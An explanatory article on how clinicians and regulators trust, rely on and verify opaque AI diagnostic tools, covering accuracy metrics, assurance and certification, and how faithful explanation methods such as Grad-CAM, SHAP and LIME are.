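# Trust in AI explanations and the verification of competence in safety-critical decisions

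## Trust, explanation and competence: the basic ideas

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read medical scans, and the aviation industry is exploring it for cockpits and air traffic control. Much of this software gives an answer without a reason. When a wrong answer can kill, the people who work with the system want to know why it gave that answer, and the authorities that license it want proof that it is rarely wrong. These demands have to be met separately, because a system can be right almost every time without giving reasons, or give fluent reasons and still be wrong half the time.

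Both demands arise in breast screening. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how radiologists at a large American hospital read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, with an AI tool. In published research, the tool identified cancers at a rate close to that of trained radiologists. Each radiologist formed her own opinion of the images, then clicked a button to display shapes over the spots that the tool had classified as malignant. The tool gave no further information. In most observed cases, the marks did not match the radiologist's opinion. One doctor could not see why the tool had marked some calcifications (calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer) but not others nearby: "They all look identical to me." Radiologists in her department saw over a hundred patients on a typical day and spent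 less than three minutes on each.

Whether the radiologist will follow the tool's mark is a question about behaviour, which researchers answer by watching people or running experiments. Whether she should follow it depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with a radiologist like her about a patient like this one, and on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. A regulator has to decide whether anyone may use the tool at all, on thousands of future patients, and what evidence would justify allowing it.

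The answers to these questions can differ. The breast radiologists in the study mostly dismissed the marks, but it is not known whether they were right to do so, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to the patients. The tool was in use throughout as an aid, on terms that required radiologists to form their own opinion before looking at its marks.

### Trust and reliance

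Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system without checking each output, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output, whatever one thinks of the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds that trust involves accepting vulnerability to the other party. A radiologist who distrusts an AI tool may still order a biopsy because the tool marked a scan, since she would have to answer for a missed cancer. A colleague who trusts the tool may still overrule it. Researchers can therefore measure trust with a questionnaire, but they need a record of decisions to measure reliance.

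Sources differ on whether trust is distinct from reliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combines the two in the glossary of its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which defines reliance as the state of a user "choosing to depend on or to trust in" the system. Some philosophers think trust requires more than a willingness to depend. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) discusses the idea that trusting an AI with medical advice might involve something more than the way one relies on a boat to stay afloat. For safety, it is enough to define trust as a willingness to depend, because patients are harmed by what doctors do.

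Appropriate reliance means following an AI system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated suggestion instead of weighing the other evidence.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI tool is weak evidence of whether the doctor has learned that the tool is usually right or has started looking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, using a tool approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They plainly came to rely on it more, but either explanation could account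 for the change. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too coarse a measure to settle which explanation is right. That would require establishing which of the flagged scans really showed a clot.

### Why a readable network is still opaque

Most current image-reading tools use a neural network. A network for mammograms starts with the brightness of each pixel. Its first layer multiplies these values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum (setting negative sums to zero, for instance) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. After many layers, the network outputs a single number, such as 0.83, and the software draws a mark on the image if that number exceeds a threshold.

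An engineer with access to the network can print every weight and every intermediate sum. In this sense, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes such networks as fully transparent mathematically. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls this transparency "numerically trivial" because nobody can survey the numbers as a whole.

The printout contains no reasons. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), this is because there are far too many operations for a person to take in, and the individual operations are hard to interpret. A radiologist thinks about ragged edges, density and growth since last year's scan, but no single weight in the network stands for raggedness. The network's response to a ragged edge typically depends on a great many weights, which also contribute to its response to other things. The full list of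 calculations therefore does very little to explain why the network picked out a particular spot.

No designer chose the network's weights, so no one can ask a designer what a given weight is for. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output on an example with the correct answer and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers understand this procedure well, but they generally cannot state the rule that the finished network ended up following. The radiologist's complaint is about the opacity of a prediction, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes from the opacity of the learning that produced the network.

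*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts a well-known classification of three sources of opacity: complexity, a user's lack of technical skill, and secrecy by a company or state. Even a very simple model is a black box to a hospital if the vendor refuses to disclose it. A contract or court order can end secrecy, and training can remedy a lack of skill, but none of these reduces complexity. The source of opacity hardly matters to a doctor during screening. Lebovitz and colleagues describe opacity as arising during use, when a doctor has no practical way to find out the reasoning behind a result.

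An opaque system is one whose individual outputs people cannot trace to understandable reasons. It may or may not be accurate. Its opposite is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own workings explain its outputs. For example, a rule might give two points for a ragged edge, two for growth since the last scan and one for a close relative with the disease, and recommend a biopsy at three points or more. If a patient scores four, anyone can see that the recommendation came from the edge and the growth.

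What counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human understands, and holds that those terms should come from knowledge of the task. For a radiologist, this means an explanation should refer to features such as the shape of a calcification rather than list the model's weights. To explain an opaque system in such terms, developers usually add a post hoc explanation, which is produced separately from the computation that gave the output. One method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Because the explanation is produced separately, it can be clear and plausible but wrong about how the system reached its output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the output, and it varies widely between types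 of explanation.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool gets right, is close to useless for judging a tool that detects rare conditions. Suppose 50 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease. A tool that outputs "healthy" for everybody is right 9,950 times, an accuracy of 99.5%, but misses every patient.

Two other figures show the problem. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. The tool that calls everyone healthy has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. The table compares it with an imaginary tool that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%.

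| Result in 10,000 people, 50 of them ill | "Healthy" for everybody | 90% sensitivity, 96% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 0 | 45 |
| Ill people missed | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 0 | 398 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The useful tool has the lower accuracy because it makes more mistakes in total, and accuracy counts every mistake equally. But most of its mistakes are false alarms, which lead to further tests, and few are missed patients.

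The table also shows that only 45 of the 443 people the useful tool flags are ill. Roughly nine in ten of its alarms are therefore false, even though it finds nine in ten of the sick. This surprises many people at first, but it happens because the disease is rare, so 4% of the very large healthy group is many more people than 90% of the very small sick group. In a clinic where half the patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 96% of the alarms correct.

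Developers can usually trade sensitivity against specificity. If they lower the threshold at which the software draws a mark, it catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. A claim about sensitivity therefore means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

A single performance figure also does not show which patients a tool misses. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that detects 95% of the nodules on chest scans, compared with 90% for radiologists. He thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the tool should replace radiologists, because they will find some of the nodules it misses. How many nodules the tool and a radiologist find together depends on how much their misses overlap. Out of 100 nodules, the tool misses five and the radiologist ten. If the radiologist's ten include all five of the tool's, together they find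 95, no more than the tool alone. If they miss none of the same nodules, together they find all 100. Both totals assume that the radiologist keeps every correct finding from either source, and neither accounts for false alarms.

### Safety-critical decisions and competence

A decision is safety-critical when a mistake can do severe harm that is hard to reverse, often with little time to check. Reading a mammogram is an example, because the woman either goes home, perhaps with a growing tumour, or goes on to further tests and possibly a biopsy, with the physical, emotional and financial burdens those bring. How much the software does by itself also matters. An FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, grades risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber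 Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) shows that industry has accepted that structure in principle.

Errors in this kind of work are rare and hard to observe, which severely limits what testing alone can establish. In the example above, a clinic would have to screen 10,000 people to see the useful tool miss five patients, and each miss would leave a person's illness untreated. A missed cancer may also come to light only years later and in another hospital, and the radiologist who sent the patient home may never hear of it.

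A machine is competent if its rate of harmful error is low enough on its intended task and in its intended conditions. This failure rate is the probability of a harmful error per case, per hour or per mile, depending on the activity, and it can be estimated statistically. Someone must judge how low is low enough, based on how much harm is acceptable, and be accountable for that judgement. The idea of competence has some use among regulators. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from a professional society for regulatory affairs, describes the agency's proposal as a "competency-based approach".

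A system's operational domain is the set of stated conditions in which it should work and for which its makers claim to have evidence. For a mammography tool, these might include the patients' ages, the make of the X-ray machine, and whether the women come for routine screening or because they have found a lump. A sensitivity of 90% measured inside the domain does not guarantee any particular sensitivity outside it.

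Writing the domain down is hard because the description has to include everything that matters. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that falls inside the domain as described but would have fallen outside it if the description had included one more parameter. If the makers of a mammography tool specified age and machine but forgot about breast implants, a woman with implants would be such a case. The test results might not apply to her even though she met every specified condition.

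### Validation, assurance and certification

Validation means showing with evidence that a system does its intended job in its real setting. Machine-learning engineers often use the word for an earlier step, in which they try versions of a model on a set of examples and keep the best. EASA's glossary follows the engineers' usage, defining a "validation data set" as data for tuning a model. The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks them not to use the word for training and tuning when they apply to market a device. The guidance takes its definition from the device quality rules then in force, which call for objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. It was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to issue a final version.

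The word "validated" is ambiguous in a way that can mislead people in practice. "Validated on 20,000 mammograms" may mean that a company tested the finished tool on images it had not used in development. It may also mean that the company used those images to choose among candidate versions. In that case, the tool's score on them overstates its performance, because the company chose that version partly for how well it fit those particular images.

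Assurance is broader than validation. It includes all the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough, including evidence about how people built it. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, lists under AI assurance the definition of requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. EASA includes the data on the grounds that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the process that formed it. For the mammography tool, assurance would cover who labelled the training images and how they settled disagreements, as well as the final test score.

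Certification is an authority's formal finding that the assurance meets its rules. In aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) defines it as recognition, based on an appropriate assessment, that a product, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. The authority gives that recognition by issuing a certificate. The regulation distinguishes certification from a declaration, in which a company states in writing, on its sole responsibility, that it complies. It uses "oversight" to mean the authority's continuing checks that the requirements are still met. Human oversight of AI, by contrast, is an arrangement in which a person can understand, override or stop the system, as the radiologist overrides it when she dismisses a mark.

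## Why people distrust an accurate system that gives no reasons

The breast radiologists dismissed most of their AI tool's marks, despite its good published record. Stubbornness may explain some of this, but a doctor who doubts an accurate tool can also be reasoning well, because the tool's accuracy is an average over many patients and she has to decide about one.

### When a doctor and a tool disagree

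Suppose a doctor and a tool each judge whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and half the patients have one. The tool is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, whether or not the patient has a fracture. Their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to be wrong on an image the doctor misjudges than on any other.

The tool and the doctor disagree when exactly one of them is right. The tool alone is right in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the doctor alone in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the tool is right in 14.25 ÷ 18.5 = 77% of those. If the doctor knows only their average accuracies, she should accept the tool's answer.

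Now suppose the doctor is right 99% of the time on images of this kind. Only the tool is right in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95%, so the tool is right in just 16% of their disagreements. She should keep her own answer when they disagree, even though the tool is still right 95% of the time.

She often does not know which kind of image she is looking at. Suppose she gets half of all images right 99% of the time and the other half 71% of the time, for an average of 85%. If she could tell the halves apart, she would trust herself on the first and the tool on the second, and would be right in 97% of cases. If she cannot, her best policy is to follow the tool every time and be right in 95%. A bare "yes" from the tool does not help her tell the halves apart, but a reason might.

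The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the doctor also misread every image that the tool misread, the tool would be right in every disagreement. The proportion of people who are sick matters too. If the error rates stayed the same but only 50 in 10,000 people screened had the disease, the tool would be right less than 2% of the time when it flagged someone the doctor considered healthy. The doctor might still order another test, because a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless scan.

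In *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators about a planned tool for estimating how long a patient with heart failure would survive with an implanted pump. Some patients doubted that the estimate would apply to them. One said that "everybody has their own risk factor", and others thought that no calculation could account for a patient's determination to change. The physicians said that an explanation was particularly important when the estimate contradicted their own judgement.

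A doctor may also know something that the tool does not. HIV clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) said patients' social circumstances were central to how they themselves assessed risk. If a clinician has just learned that a patient lost his home, and the tool works from last year's records, she has good grounds to discount its estimate. But if the tool gives no reasons, she cannot check whether it has already taken his housing into account.

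### Patients unlike those in the data

A tool's accuracy can also fall sharply outside its operational domain. Suppose the fracture tool is right only 70% of the time on a group of patients it wasn't designed for, while the doctor is still right 85% of the time. The tool is then right in 29% of their disagreements instead of 77%. Its output looks the same either way, so the doctor has to work out whether the patient belongs to that group.

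The physicians in the heart-pump study had worries of this kind. They expected a model trained on patients with older pumps to do worse for patients with newer ones. They also had limited trust in models trained only on people who had received a pump, because the outcomes of people who declined one or did not qualify were also worth learning from. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues found that physicians and patients cared more about where the data came from than about how the algorithm worked. A good description of the training data would answer many of their questions without explaining how the network works. It would not help with a characteristic that nobody thought to record, such as breast implants.

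Some tools display their own uncertainty, which could warn users that an output may be wrong. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues watched Danish psychologists try a model that estimates which of four treatments suits a patient and plots its uncertainty. The psychologists found the plots helpful, but they would trust the model only for low-risk work such as a first screening before an interview, and they wanted continuing data on its performance. Their caution is reasonable, because a machine-learning model can show little uncertainty when it is wrong, and may do so for a patient unlike any in its training data.

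Clinicians also trust AI less when the patient is sicker. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine, at a health system in Atlanta. Three-quarters said they would trust an AI recommendation for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. One physician interviewed for the study worried about groups of patients on whom there is little data. The lower figure could reflect that concern, since critically ill patients may well be less typical, or it could reflect the greater danger of mistakes with them. The respondents were volunteers judging hypothetical situations, and most had never used AI clinically.

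### Visible mistakes and invisible successes

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) summarises early experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it made better predictions than people did (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2002; Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). This became known as algorithm aversion. In a simulated factory, where people used an automated system to spot faulty items, Yu and colleagues found that the system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

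Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people relied more willingly on an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. In 2018, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite of aversion. People trusted predictions about matters such as the popularity of songs more when they thought an algorithm, rather than a human expert, had made them. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's prediction and their own. A doctor with an AI tool faces the same choice, since she usually has her own opinion before she considers the tool's.

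In medicine, a tool's mistakes also stand out because a doctor spots them most easily when she already knows the right answer. When the tool is right and she is wrong, she may never find out. In the fracture example, the two agree in 81.5% of cases. A doctor who took her own readings as the truth would therefore put the tool's accuracy at 81.5%, when it is really 95%. She would count every disagreement as the tool's error, including the 77% in which the tool was right. A doctor can therefore keep an honest record and still conclude that a good tool is less accurate than she is.

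Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians, most of whom did not trust the programs now used to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One called the programs "wildly inaccurate". The distrust is at least partly deserved, since studies have found that current programs still make mistakes that a clinician has to catch. Some distrust also comes from training. Several of the clinicians had learned early in their training to ignore the automated reading, so a young doctor may distrust the software before ever seeing it make a mistake.

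### Having to answer for the decision

One junior doctor told the interviewers about an ECG that the machine had labelled as a STEMI, a severe type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. The doctor looked for signs of one, could not find them, and said, "I was terrified." The label did not point to any part of the trace, so there was nothing specific to check. The patient might die if the doctor ignored a correct label, and would undergo an unnecessary emergency procedure if the doctor acted on a wrong one. In either case, the doctor would have to explain what happened.

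When a colleague asks why a patient had a particular treatment, the tool's average accuracy is a weak answer. "The tool is right 95% of the time" is a reason to consult it, but does not address whatever was unusual about that patient. The clinicians in the ECG study thought that patients wanted to know that a clinician was responsible for the outcome. Some of the heart-pump physicians thought they might need an explanation to discuss the risks with their patients. Uncertainty about who is responsible for an AI's errors is also a significant obstacle to clinicians adopting it, according to an earlier account that Wu and colleagues build on.

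Responsibility can also lead people to follow a tool's advice, as with the radiologist who distrusts the tool but orders the biopsy anyway. The interviews are good evidence that clinicians feel the burden of responsibility, but they do not show how often it changes a decision or in which direction.

### How people treat unexplained advice

Experiments better show what people actually do, though most involve members of the public and low stakes. Yin and colleagues asked 1,994 people recruited online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. The researchers told some people that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so any difference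 between the groups had to come from the stated figure.

The model's stated accuracy had a small effect on how often people agreed with it. According to Buijsman, people agreed with the model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate. These percentages include all the cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, so they overstate how often the model changed anyone's mind. The stated accuracy had a larger effect on how often people switched after initially disagreeing with the model.

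Halfway through, after 20 predictions, each participant saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. Agreement with the model then rose in every group, even among people who had expected it to be right 95% of the time. This seems to contradict the work on algorithm aversion, because participants had just learned that the model had made four mistakes, but they never found out which predictions were wrong. They could also compare the two scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 had matched the model's, so nearly everyone would have done better by copying it.

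Yin and colleagues conclude that people mainly compared the model's record with their own. The exception was people who had been told the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. They did not rely on it significantly more even if their own score was lower. The researchers suggest asking people to make their own predictions first, so that they can see how good they are at the task. That works for speed dating, where the answers are already known, but a radiologist could not get such a score until somebody had established which of her patients had cancer.

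In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI tool's verdict and then answered again, earning a small payment for each correct decision. The tool had been right 86% of the time in testing. Buijsman reports that participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the tool, although it was far more accurate than they were, and so gained nothing from it.

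The details do not support that reading. The 72% covers only disagreements in which the participant was right and the tool was wrong. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the tool was right on exactly half of them, and they gave participants no figure for its accuracy. The 100 people who received advice without explanations were right 55.5% of the time before they saw it, slightly more often than the tool, so they lost no accuracy overall by keeping their own answers.

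The experiment shows how bad people can be at telling good advice from bad. Participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when the tool was wrong, and 70% of the time when the tool was right and they were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest that they mostly just kept the answer they had started with.

What people say about a system only roughly predicts whether they will follow its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but stated willingness accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did.

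### What people say they want

Surveys about explanations seem to give contradictory results. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Representative samples in both countries rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". Their ratings averaged about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and were higher when more was at stake. In another of the studies, people thought explanations almost as important for a system that was right 90% of the time as for one that was right 60% of the time.

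The preference changed when more explanation meant less accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues gave people a slider that ran from a completely accurate system with no explanations to a completely explainable one with no accuracy. On average, people moved it towards accuracy, and slightly further when the stakes were high. The preference was modest, with the average position about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied) from the midpoint. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions may have tilted the result by describing accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes.

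Two British citizens' juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, considered the same trade-off for much longer (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). Each had 18 members, who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. They chose between a system that gave full explanations but was less accurate than a human expert, one that was as accurate as the expert and gave partial explanations, and one that was more accurate than the expert but gave none.

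| Use of the system | Jurors who chose the most accurate, unexplained system (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 33 (92%) |
| Selecting job applicants | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 8 (22%) |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not comfortable with handing more decisions over entirely to machines as the machines improved, so they were not unusually fond of automation. High stakes cannot explain the split either, since a criminal case can matter as much to a person as a kidney. In medicine, the jurors cared most about getting the right diagnosis or a kidney that the body would accept. They valued explanations because people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and because explanations would help humans find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation in both ways, but a stroke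 patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

Clinicians' answers vary in a similar way. All 57 respondents in the Atlanta survey rated transparency important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its output increases their trust. Yet most of the British ECG readers did not particularly want to know how a future program reached its conclusions, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted "to know less" because there was already too much to deal with. This result is more credible because Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues were developing an explainable ECG program themselves and had no obvious interest in finding that explanations mattered less than accuracy.

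Much of the contradiction arises because the studies asked different questions. The Atlanta clinicians could call transparency important without giving anything up, whereas the jurors had to accept more wrong diagnoses to get explanations. The jurors and the ECG readers were also assured that the system was accurate, an assurance no doctor has when treating a patient. People with that assurance have little need to check the system's reasoning, but a doctor without it may want reasons because she cares about accuracy and has no other way to judge it for the patient in front of her. Only 47% of the clinicians in the Atlanta survey agreed that AI provides reliable insights, so most of them were not prepared to assume the accuracy that the jurors had been told to assume.

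## How explanations are made and whether they match what the system did

An explanation can help that doctor judge an output only if it reflects what the system did. Developers can produce explanations in several ways, which differ in the information they use from the system and in how they go wrong.

### Heat maps over an image

A heat map is a layer of colour over a scan, brightest over the parts of the image that most raised a chosen output, such as the score for cancer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes at least ten versions of one technique for making heat maps. A widely used version, Grad-CAM, starts with the image, the network and the score to be explained.

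Each layer of an image network produces grids of numbers called feature maps. Roughly speaking, each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the grids from a late layer and works out how much the cancer score would change if the numbers in each grid rose slightly. The average of these effects over all positions is the grid's weight. The software then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results position by position and sets negative totals to zero:

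$$\text{heat}(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Here A_k(x,y) is the number in grid k at position (x,y), and w_k is the grid's weight. Suppose two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. Where they hold 3 and 2, the heat is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Where they hold 1 and 4, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to zero, so the map is blank there.

The map therefore leaves out evidence against cancer. It is also coarse because late layers have few positions. A network that takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels may end with a grid of 7 by 7. A bright patch over a calcification shows where something mattered, but not whether it was the shape, the density or the number of specks. With this map, the radiologist would still not know why her tool had marked some calcifications and not others.

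### Numbers for each feature

When the inputs are separate facts about a patient, an explanation can give each fact a number. Lundberg and Lee introduced a popular method for this, SHAP, in 2017. It borrows from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally.

Suppose an opaque tool scores the risk of breast cancer from 0 to 100. It starts at 10 and adds 20 for a lump with a ragged edge, 10 for growth since the last scan, and 12 for a close relative with the disease. If the edge is ragged and the lump has grown, the tool adds another 30. A patient with all three features scores 82, and the explanation has to divide the 72 points above the starting score among those features.

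The method imagines revealing the features to the tool one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In three of the orders, the edge comes before growth and adds 20 points. In the other three it comes after growth, triggers the extra 30 and adds 50. The edge's Shapley value is the average, 35. Growth gets 25 by the same reasoning and the relative gets 12, which makes 72 in all. The general formula for feature i is:

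$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all n features, S is a group of features already revealed, and v(S) is the tool's score when it has only the features in S. The bracket is what feature i adds to that score when it is revealed next, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

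These figures add up correctly but can still mislead. A doctor who reads that growth contributed 25 points might expect a score of 57 without it. The score would be 42, because it would also lose the 30-point bonus. The Shapley values split that bonus evenly between edge and growth without showing that it exists.

The calculation is harder for a real network. Three features have eight combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Most networks also need a value for every input, so the software has to replace a hidden feature with something, such as the average or values from other patients, and the choice affects the answer.

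### Simple models that imitate the opaque one

Another approach ignores the system's internal workings and fits a simpler model to its behaviour. LIME, the best-known version, dates from 2016. It makes many copies of one patient's record, changes values such as age or a blood result, and runs the system on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original record. The doctor sees the few features with the largest weights in that formula.

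Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, point out that an imitation of an opaque system learns from that system's predictions rather than from the original data, so a good imitation copies the system's mistakes. This is useful for explaining the system, but a sensible-looking formula is no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### Similar cases and interpretable models

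Some tools explain an output by showing scans from past patients. The software takes the numbers that the network computed for the new scan, finds the stored scans with the closest numbers and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses. A radiologist can judge these scans for herself, but she can't see why the network's numbers for them are close. Two scans may look similar to her because both show a lump, while their numbers are close because the scans came from the same machine. Unless the system decides by comparing cases, the display is also a post hoc explanation.

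An interpretable model avoids this problem. The biopsy scoring rule from earlier adds up points for the patient's features, and that sum is the whole computation. Babic and colleagues also count small decision trees and linear formulas as interpretable, but concede that even these take some training to read correctly. If software decides whether an edge is ragged, the scoring rule's sum would still be clear, but one of the numbers in it would come from an opaque network.

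### Why a right answer can come with a wrong explanation

If an imitation matched the opaque system on every input, the hospital could use the imitation and discard the original. Babic and colleagues conclude that the match cannot be perfect. Suppose the two agree on 95 patients in 100. They are equally accurate on those 95, so any advantage that justifies using the opaque system must come from the other five, where the imitation fails to reproduce its output.

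This argument applies less to LIME, which only has to match the system for patients very similar to the one in question. But two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a fracture tool has learned to recognise images from a portable X-ray machine, which the hospital uses for people too badly hurt to move. A second model that imitates the tool using only descriptions of the bone might predict its answers well, because badly hurt people often have visible breaks. Its explanation would be the break. The patient may have one, in which case the output is right and the explanation makes medical sense, even though the tool was responding to the machine.

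Babic and colleagues say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding". They also warn that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to account for.

### Testing an explanation against the system

Researchers check whether an explanation is faithful by changing something in the system or its input and seeing whether the explanation and the output respond as they should. They can't judge faithfulness by how reasonable the explanation looks, as the fracture example shows.

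One test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer detect cancer, so a heat map that depends on what it learned should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, another popular method, stayed much the same because they mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues put eight heat-map methods through a set of checks on chest X-rays, including randomised weights, and all eight failed at least one. Even a map that passes the randomisation test can point to the wrong place, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights.

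A deletion test hides the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes, compared with hiding random features. A large change suggests that the features mattered. But a scan with a grey square over a lump is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the lump is hidden. The test can also wrongly reject a faithful explanation. If a tool flags cancer whenever it finds either a ragged edge or growth, and a patient has both, hiding one changes nothing even though the tool responded to each.

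In the most convincing test, researchers plant a cause and check whether the explanation identifies it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. But researchers plant causes they can describe, and snow is easy to see. If a classifier relied on a faint difference between images from two scanners, a person might not recognise that cause in any explanation.

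### When methods disagree

The imaginary cancer tool also shows why methods can contradict each other even when the arithmetic is correct. One method could measure how many points each feature adds to the starting score on its own, and another could measure how many points the patient's score would lose without it. The results differ from each other and from the Shapley values.

| Feature | Added on its own | Shapley value | Lost if removed |
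|---|---|---|---|
| Ragged edge | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Growth | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Close relative | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In one column the relative matters more than growth, and in the others it matters much less. A doctor who saw only "the main factors" would not know which question the software had answered.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units real cases in which two methods explained the same alert differently. The alerts came from a system that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For one patient, the methods gave different lists of three factors for a correct alert. The vital sign that later set off the hospital's standard alarm came first in one list and was missing from the other. For a second patient, both lists included the vital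 sign but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were not very concerned, provided the alert was accurate. Several said they would examine the patient whatever the explanation, and one senior doctor remarked that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. That attitude is reasonable for an alert that mainly brings someone to the bedside, but would be less reasonable if the listed factor decided the treatment. The clinicians were also discussing alerts chosen because they were correct, and staff on a ward don't know in advance which alerts are correct.

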